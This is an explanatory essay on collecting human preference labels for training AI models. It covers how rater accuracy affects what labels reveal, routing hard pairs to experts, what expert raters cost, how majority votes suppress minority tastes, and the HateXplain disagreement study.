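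Suppose Application papers were worth 6 points instead of 8. ICLR's average would fall to 5.0 and ICML's to 5.2, so the system should recommend ICML instead. But the order of the paper types would stay the same, and the professor with β = 50 would still prefer Application to Benchmark papers practically every time. The system could not tell whether Application papers were worth 6 points or 8, however often it asked this professor.

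A rater who sometimes errs can reveal how much better one option is, as well as which one is better, because mistakes are more common when the options are close. A perfectly reliable rater reveals only which is better. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into the best argument against always asking the expert. For example, a professor with β = 1 would prefer the Application paper 95% of the time if it were worth 8 and 73% of the time if it were worth 6, so about 16 answers would usually be enough to tell which it is worth. Freedman and colleagues suggest that even their professor with β = 0.01 can be useful in this way, but it would take about 40,000 of that professor's answers to tell 8 from 6.

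A rater can therefore be too careless as well as too careful. The table shows roughly how many judgements of one pair it takes to measure the quality difference to within 10%, if the rater's β is known.

| Rater's accuracy on the pair | Judgements needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2,500 |
| 75% | 440 |
| 90% | 230 |
| 99% | 480 |
| 99.9% | 2,100 |

The most informative rater is right about 92% of the time, so the expert from the earlier examples, at 90%, is close to ideal. The weaker rater, at 60%, provides about as little information as one who errs once in a thousand judgements.

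A lower β is an advantage only if the team knows the rater's β and is already fairly sure which option is better. If the team doesn't know β, it can't tell whether the mistakes come from the rater or from the pair. A rater who is right 75% of the time might have a β of 1.1 on a pair with Δ = 1, or a β of 2.2 on a pair with half that difference. Barnett and colleagues calculated the most informative β for many starting beliefs. When both options seemed equally likely to be better, or when the size of the difference was very uncertain, the most rational rater was the best to ask. A lower β, sometimes around 1, was best when the belief was narrow and clearly favoured one option.

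They then simulated 21 raters with β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The task was to learn how much cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness mattered in a restaurant. At each of 100 steps, the program drew two restaurants at random and asked the rater whose answer was expected to reduce its error most. Over 100 repetitions, choosing raters this way gave more accurate results than always asking the rater with β = 4, always asking a rater with β = 1, or choosing at random. The best β was high at first, when the program was still learning which features people liked, and fell as it moved on to how much they liked them.

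These raters were much more accurate than their βs suggest. A difference of 20 points between two restaurants was not unusual in the simulation, and on such a pair even the rater with β = 0.2 is right 98% of the time. The result is a reason not to pay extra for near-perfect raters, but it doesn't support hiring people who are often wrong. A developer could also ask an expert to grade the size of a difference, which the simulated raters could not do.

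### A small panel with a good record

ATS and the method from Barnett and colleagues both need a model of every rater. A much simpler method is to rank people by past accuracy and average the answers of the top few. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies, such as guesses of temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. Their paper, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, is an early draft of *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014). The table shows each method's average error as a share of the average individual's error, so lower is better.

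| Whose answers count | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, averaged | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| The best person over all past rounds | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| The best person in the last round | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| The top 2 to 10 over all past rounds, averaged | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| The top 2 to 10 in the last round, averaged | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Small panels clearly beat the single best person in all four comparisons. Their advantage over the whole crowd was smaller, and on average it was statistically clear only for economists chosen by their performance in the last round. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an account of the research from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Soll explains that the ten economists with the best record over the previous five quarters beat the full panel, and that adding more forecasters to those ten made the average worse.

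The person with the best record does badly because a good record is partly luck. The economist who topped one newspaper's ranking for the second half of 2005 came 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation, out of about 50, in the next half-year. The same would happen with preference raters. If 50 raters were each right 75% of the time and took a test of 20 pairs, the top scorer would get 19 or 20 right about 70% of the time. A team might mistake that person for an expert.

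Other studies have found the same advantage elsewhere. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* reports that small groups of fantasy football players, chosen in advance on past performance, beat the larger crowd. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small, elite groups of forecasters did better than large ones, whether they traded in a market or answered a poll. However, *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, which scored people on training images before using their labels, reports that it is unclear how many people the group should include.

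Preference labels differ from these cases in two ways. Anyone can check forecasters' records once the true figures are known, but a team can check its raters this way only if it creates test pairs with known answers. Numerical errors also cancel more easily than wrong votes, because one person can guess too high and another too low. With Abramowitz and Mattei's five raters, whose accuracies ran from 0.6 to 0.9, cutting the panel to the top three raises the majority vote's accuracy only from 82% to 83%, still well below the best rater's 90%. The panel of three mainly protects against choosing the wrong judge, since accuracy would drop to 70% if the team mistakenly relied on the second-best rater alone.

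### Sending only the difficult pairs to an expert

A team can use different raters for different pairs. Suppose crowdworkers are right 75% of the time and charge $1 a label, and an expert is right 90% of the time and charges $10. Two crowdworkers judge each pair independently, and the expert judges only the pairs on which they disagree. The crowdworkers agree on 62.5% of pairs, and when they agree they are right 90% of the time. The final labels are therefore as accurate as the expert's, but cost $5.75 each on average instead of $10.

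Routing costs less than using the expert for everything, but it is not always the best way to buy training data. If new pairs cost nothing, single crowd labels on new pairs still give more value per dollar, with each label valued at (2p − 1)². Routing is better when each pair costs more than about $2 to prepare, or when individual labels have to be right, as in a test set.

The method's weakness is that both crowdworkers can make the same error. On a misleading pair, where each is right only 40% of the time, both will choose the wrong answer 36% of the time, and the pair won't go to the expert. The same problem arises when AI models do the first round of judging, since even a unanimous panel like Kohli's can be wrong. Sending the expert a random sample of the agreed pairs would show how often the agreed answer is wrong.

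*Mix and Match* (2018) tested a similar division of labour for judging whether documents answer a search query, using two collections already labelled by both crowdworkers and trusted judges. The first method used advance knowledge of where disagreement was greatest and gave those topics to the trusted judges first. A real team would not have that information, so the second method gave the trusted judges the documents that most affected the final evaluation. The researchers call the approach promising for accuracy and cost. For preference data, the second method would give experts the pairs where a wrong label does the most harm, such as those about medical advice, even if the crowd agrees.

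### Two experts who talk it over

When two experts disagree, they can discuss the comparison instead of asking a third to break the tie. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to build a test for models that score edited images. Two specialists in generative AI worked together to review five edited versions of a picture, pointed out flaws to each other, and submitted one ranking when they agreed.

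To check the method, the researchers had four experts work alone and eight others work in pairs on the same images. The table shows how often all four individuals, or all four pairs, gave the same verdict.

| What they judged | Four individuals | Four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the edit followed the instruction | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Whether the rest of the picture stayed the same | 82.9% | 95.0% |
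| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% |

Luo and colleagues attribute the 12-point gain on the second row to the kind of mistake involved. A slight distortion in the background is easy to miss but easy to confirm once somebody points it out. The same should be true of a bug in a program or a false citation, but is less likely to be true of tone.

The trial was small and measured agreement rather than accuracy. Pairs also took longer than individuals, and the researchers did not compare them with two experts who worked separately and then combined their rankings. On the second row's question, an expert working alone matched the overall majority 96.4% of the time, and a pair 99.6%. That gain may justify using a second expert for a test set that many teams will use, but for training data the second expert would probably be more useful labelling other examples.

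Discussion can also give the wrong person too much influence. Mannes and colleagues cite research in which groups mistook confidence or talkativeness for expertise. Soll describes another study in which 40% of people who asked for a second opinion included their own estimate in the question, which risks pulling the adviser's answer towards it. Experts can reduce this risk by recording their verdicts first and discussing only the pairs on which they differ. This also preserves the independent labels the team needs to estimate each expert's reliability.

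### What experts cost, and what companies now buy from them

Expert time has become expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a rough measure of how far the market has shifted towards them. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals for AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

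凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes why AI companies turned to professionals. Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI had hired thousands of people to write and rate chatbot answers. By 2025, people in the industry were increasingly worried that progress would stall, because models trained on such ratings were good at sounding clever but not reliable enough for real work. Programming was an exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. For other kinds of work, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for a good result.

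One of the workers in the article, a former journalist, joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed everything that made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. After that project ended abruptly, Mercor offered her work assessing real conversations with a chatbot, including whether its tone was suitable. So companies still pay people to rate answers, but they also pay them to write the criteria for a good answer.

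Prices help to explain the change. If a lawyer paid $400 an hour takes ten minutes to compare two documents, each label costs about $67. If the lawyer is right 90% of the time, that is better value than $1 crowd labels only when the crowd labels are right less than about 55% of the time. An hour spent writing criteria also costs $400, but an AI judge can then apply them to thousands of answers. But any mistake in the criteria affects all of those answers, and the *JudgmentBench* checklists show that experts' criteria can be poor.

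A high rate doesn't guarantee a skilled rater, and a developer can't tell from the rate alone how accurate the labels will be. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which collects advertisements from the platforms' own job boards, found on December 4, 2026 that typical pay for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, though the jobs may differ a great deal.

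## When raters disagree because they want different things

A doctor who rates medical answers for an AI company can say whether a dose is safe, but has no special authority over how bluntly a chatbot should tell a patient that the dose is too high. Some patients want the plain fact and others want it put gently, so a rater who disagrees with the doctor about this has not made a mistake.

The earlier calculations assumed that one output really was better, and 0.6 was the chance that a rater would pick it. When neither is better, 0.6 is the share of people who prefer, say, the blunt answer. A majority vote of 101 randomly chosen people will still pick the blunt answer 98% of the time, but this only shows that bluntness is more popular. More raters still help, because they measure the split more precisely, as in an opinion poll. With 100 randomly chosen people, the measured share is usually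 within 10 percentage points of the true one, and with 1,000 it is usually within 3.

Plank (2022) argued in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that some disagreement between annotators is genuine, because people judge differently or because a question has several plausible answers. Annotation projects have often treated all disagreement as noise.

### How much of the disagreement is taste

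In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset with three to five raters per pair. Raters clearly disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, two answers to a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Factual errors and other faults in an answer were a cause in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Overall, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt.

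That figure probably overstates how much disagreement comes from stable differences in taste. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and they agreed only moderately with one another about which causes applied. Even when two answers differ in length, the raters may have disagreed for another reason, such as one rater's carelessness.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed, even when the training data included every rater's label.

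### Three roles for raters

Steve Coyne argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers need to decide what they are asking raters to do before they decide whom to hire. Raters can extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time for. They can give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision gives the developers a reason to act because of whom the raters represent, whether or not the decision is correct.

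| Role | Example | Whom to hire | How many | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | People who answer as the designers would | One reliable person per pair, or a few to catch slips | Majority vote |
| Give evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | People who know the subject | Depends on their accuracy and whether they share errors | Majority or weighted vote |
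| Give evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | A representative sample | Hundreds or more, as in a poll | Keep the vote shares |
| Decide for a population | Should the system say who won the 2020 US election? | A random, representative sample | Enough to include every sizeable group | Whatever rule is fair, often majority vote |

Coyne gives the examples but not the numbers of raters, which follow from the purpose of each role. The jury theorem gives a reason to have more raters judge each pair only when the question is one of fact. If raters stand in for the designers, a thousand of them are no better than one who knows exactly what the designers want.

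The roles also require different checks. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That test is sensible for raters who extend the designers' judgement, but it would make a sample unrepresentative of the public. Coyne warns that a company could select raters who agree with its staff and then present the result as the public's choice. The company would appear to share responsibility for the system's behaviour while keeping control of it.

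Vague instructions can mix the roles within one dataset. A rater told to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may wonder whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgement. Raters who are asked "Would most people find this offensive?" give evidence about a community, while those asked "Should the system be able to say this?" make a decision. Coyne suggests that unclear wording may partly explain why raters agree so little.

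Coyne leaves tone largely to the designers because it is their product. This is an argument about who may decide, and many users might still dislike the tone the designers choose.

### Why a varied pool needs to be large

A small pool of raters can miss whole groups in the population it is meant to represent. About 40 raters worked on InstructGPT. In a random sample of 40 people, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have two members on average and a 13% chance of having none. In a sample of 1,000, it would have about 50.

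The variety of raters can also matter for questions of fact, because people who belong to a group may notice harms to it that outsiders miss. Coyne points out that this calls for a wide range of raters, but their proportions need not match the population's.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how ratings from different groups affect the models trained on them. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's.

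The researchers also compared ways of handling disagreement, using seven language models. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for only the answers on which all raters agreed. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging each answer's ratings, which removes the record of who disagreed, reduced toxicity almost as much, by 0.229. The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority votes on a five-point scale than for keeping each view separate. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the results, so the measured reductions depend on its standard of toxicity.

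### Why a hired crowd is rarely representative

A large pool of raters can still be unrepresentative of a product's users. Suppose 60% of people aged 45 or under prefer blunt answers, 30% of older people do, and the users are evenly divided between the two age groups. Then 45% of users prefer bluntness. In a pool with four younger raters for every older one, like the pool behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant, 54% would prefer it, so a majority vote would choose the style less popular with users, however large the pool grew.

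Pollsters have ways to deal with this. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, recommend that developers define the population they want to represent, set quotas for each group, recruit through several channels and reweight the answers. In the example, counting each older rater four times as much as each younger one would give the correct 45%. However, 1,000 raters would then be only as informative as 640 from a balanced sample.

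Reweighting works only for traits that the developer has recorded, and those traits may explain little of the disagreement. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Xu and colleagues report that the developers of major models virtually stopped describing their raters' backgrounds after 2022, so outsiders can seldom check how well a company has done.

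In Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 people supplied 80% of the labels. If each person's tastes are stable, labels pooled this way measure public taste no more precisely than a poll of 31 people, which has a margin of error of about 18 points. A developer who wants a representative sample therefore has to limit how many labels each person contributes.

Even a perfect sample of the public would answer only the questions the developer asked. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe that the people a system affects are typically not its raters. They argue that the public should also have a say in earlier decisions, such as whether to build the system and what its training should reward.

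### How a 60–40 majority takes everything

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a population in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. Suppose a developer collects 100 pairs that each offer this choice. With one randomly chosen rater per pair, about 40 of the labels will favour caveats. If a majority vote decides each label instead, about 35 will favour caveats with three raters per pair, about 25 with eleven, and about 2 with 101. Larger panels therefore give the minority less influence, which is useful when the minority is wrong about a fact but makes the labels a worse record of people's tastes.

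When people differ in several ways, more of them miss out on at least one thing they want. If people split 60–40 on directness, on level of detail and on formality, and the three preferences are unrelated, majority votes will match 22% of people on all three and 6% on none.

A developer can avoid this by keeping the vote shares. In the reward model's penalty, the label for the direct answer is then 0.6 instead of 1. A model that fits these labels scores the direct answer 0.41 points higher, which corresponds to a 60–40 split. Collecting a single label for each of many similar pairs has the same effect on average.

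The last stage of training can still lose the minority's preference. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system trained only to maximise its score will always give the more popular answer, even if the split is 51–49. The paper calls this preference collapse. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model softens the effect, but the result depends on the penalty's strength, λ, and on the starting model. If the starting model gives both kinds of answer equally often, λ = 1 preserves the 60–40 split, while λ = 0.1 turns it into 98–2. If the starting model already favours direct answers 80–20, even λ = 1 gives 86–14.

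Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the drift penalty with a reward for varied answers. They choose this reward so that the system's answers match the reward model's split. In tests on two small language models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%.

A system that matches the split can still give people answers they don't want. If 60% of users prefer direct answers and the system gives direct answers 60% of the time at random, those users are satisfied 60% of the time and the others 40% of the time, or 52% overall. Always giving the direct answer would satisfy 60%. Vote shares are much more useful when the system can let each user choose. They should not guide answers to questions of fact, where the system should never give a dose that 40% of raters mistakenly prefer.

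Halpern and colleagues propose training several reward models instead of one, so that the share of models preferring each answer in a pair matches the share of people who prefer it. With five equally weighted models, three would favour the direct answer and two the one with caveats. A developer could train a version of the system on each reward model, then show users several answers or let them pick a version. The researchers prove that a small set of models is enough to approximate these shares well, though finding a perfect match can be computationally intractable.

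Pooling single labels also favours one way of resolving disagreement. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites a proof that standard training on these labels amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 70% because everybody prefers it to C. The reward model will therefore score B highest, although most people's favourite is A. Whether B is a fair compromise or unfair to the majority is a value judgement that most developers make without noticing.

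Freedman proposes making the choice explicit by fitting a small reward model to each person and having a jury of these models vote on possible answers under a published rule. Under one such rule, instant runoff, A would win. So far Freedman has tried this only with simulated people.

Asking for a single winner can also create some of the conflict. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that for 79% of its prompts, picking one winner would discard at least one other answer with majority support.

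### The HateXplain study

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on about half the posts, and in 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The researchers believe that people draw the line between these two labels in different places and that a majority vote discards the minority's view.

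They trained one language model on the majority labels and another on the vote shares. They trained a third with a separate output for each of 106 workers, then averaged the outputs' predictions.

| | Majority labels | Vote shares | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on posts where all three workers agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
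| Average confidence when wrong about hate speech versus offensive | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can restore what the majority vote removed, and that developers need to change how they collect labels. The last row supports a narrower conclusion, that the model trained on majority labels was much too confident on contested posts and the other two methods reduced this overconfidence.

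The gap in accuracy is weaker evidence, because the researchers counted the majority label as correct. If every post divided the public 60–40 between two labels, a perfect model would always give the more popular one. With three random workers per post, it would match the majority label on 77% of the unanimous posts and 60% of the disputed ones. The real figures are close to these, so a large gap would appear even if the model were perfect. A model that gave the minority's view would also be marked wrong.

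The researchers also tested whether the workers had misread the posts. Each worker had highlighted the words that justified a label. When one worker chose hate speech and another chose offensive, the words they highlighted overlapped about as much (0.59, where 1 means identical) as when they chose the same label (0.57). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Misreading is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement, but a worker can read a post carefully and still be unsure which label to use.

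Muhumuza and colleagues warn that three workers per post are too few to distinguish real differences in people's standards from noise, since a two-to-one split may mean that one person misread the post. They also had no information about the workers' backgrounds. The title's claim about "minority values" is therefore plausible, but the study could not confirm it.

### Telling a mistake from a difference in values

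Hiring 300 people per post instead of three would not solve this problem if each answered once and anonymously. A split of 200 to 100 could mean that two thirds of people firmly hold one view, or that everybody is unsure and leans the same way. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many answers are collected. Such choices also can't show how many people had no preference and picked an answer only because they had to.

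Asking the same people the same question again separates lasting disagreement from passing noise. When a question splits people 60–40, two randomly chosen people disagree 48% of the time. People would contradict their own earlier answers just as often if everyone were unsure, and never if all views were settled. If they contradict themselves 32% of the time, the difference of 16 points is lasting disagreement, a third of the total. Saravanan and colleagues show that this subtraction works in general, and that adding a "no preference" option reveals the people with no view. They tested the method only on simulated data.

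The method requires the second answer to be independent of the first, so people who remember what they said will look more settled than they are. About 90 people must also answer twice to measure a 32% rate on one pair with a standard error of five percentage points, so most teams would have to combine results from many similar pairs.

A lasting disagreement between raters may still come from a mistake, since someone who believes something false will give the same wrong answer every time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues add the case of raters who understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both raters will pass any test of consistency, and the way to resolve their disagreement is to ask a clearer question.

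A team can check some of the reasons raters give. A pharmacist can check a rater's claim that an answer gives the wrong dose, but nobody can refute a rater who finds the answer too cold. Xu and colleagues report that written reasons help to explain disagreements but don't fully separate errors from real differences. People may also give a respectable reason for a choice they made on impulse. How people read may offer another clue. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that rereading was associated with agreement, and longer, looping paths through the text with disagreement.

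Raters who dissent together across many pairs probably have something in common, because random errors wouldn't keep putting the same people on the same side. The simulated minority in Crowd-PrefRL showed this pattern, but so would a group that shares a misconception or knows something the majority doesn't. Halpern and colleagues note that nobody can recover such groups from anonymous vote shares, because infinitely many combinations of groups can produce the same shares.

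Pairs with known answers can help show why a group of raters dissents. If the dissenters do as well as everyone else on factual questions about the subject, ignorance is a less likely explanation. This doesn't settle cases that mix facts and values. For example, one rater may want the system to refuse a question about medication because they overestimate the danger, while another wants it to refuse because they think strangers shouldn't give such advice.

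A developer can reduce the mixing of factual judgements and preferences by asking about them separately, for example whether the dose is correct and which wording the rater prefers. The first question can go to a few pharmacists and the second to a broad sample of patients. Coyne recommends this division but acknowledges that someone must still decide how much each answer counts when people prefer the less accurate reply.
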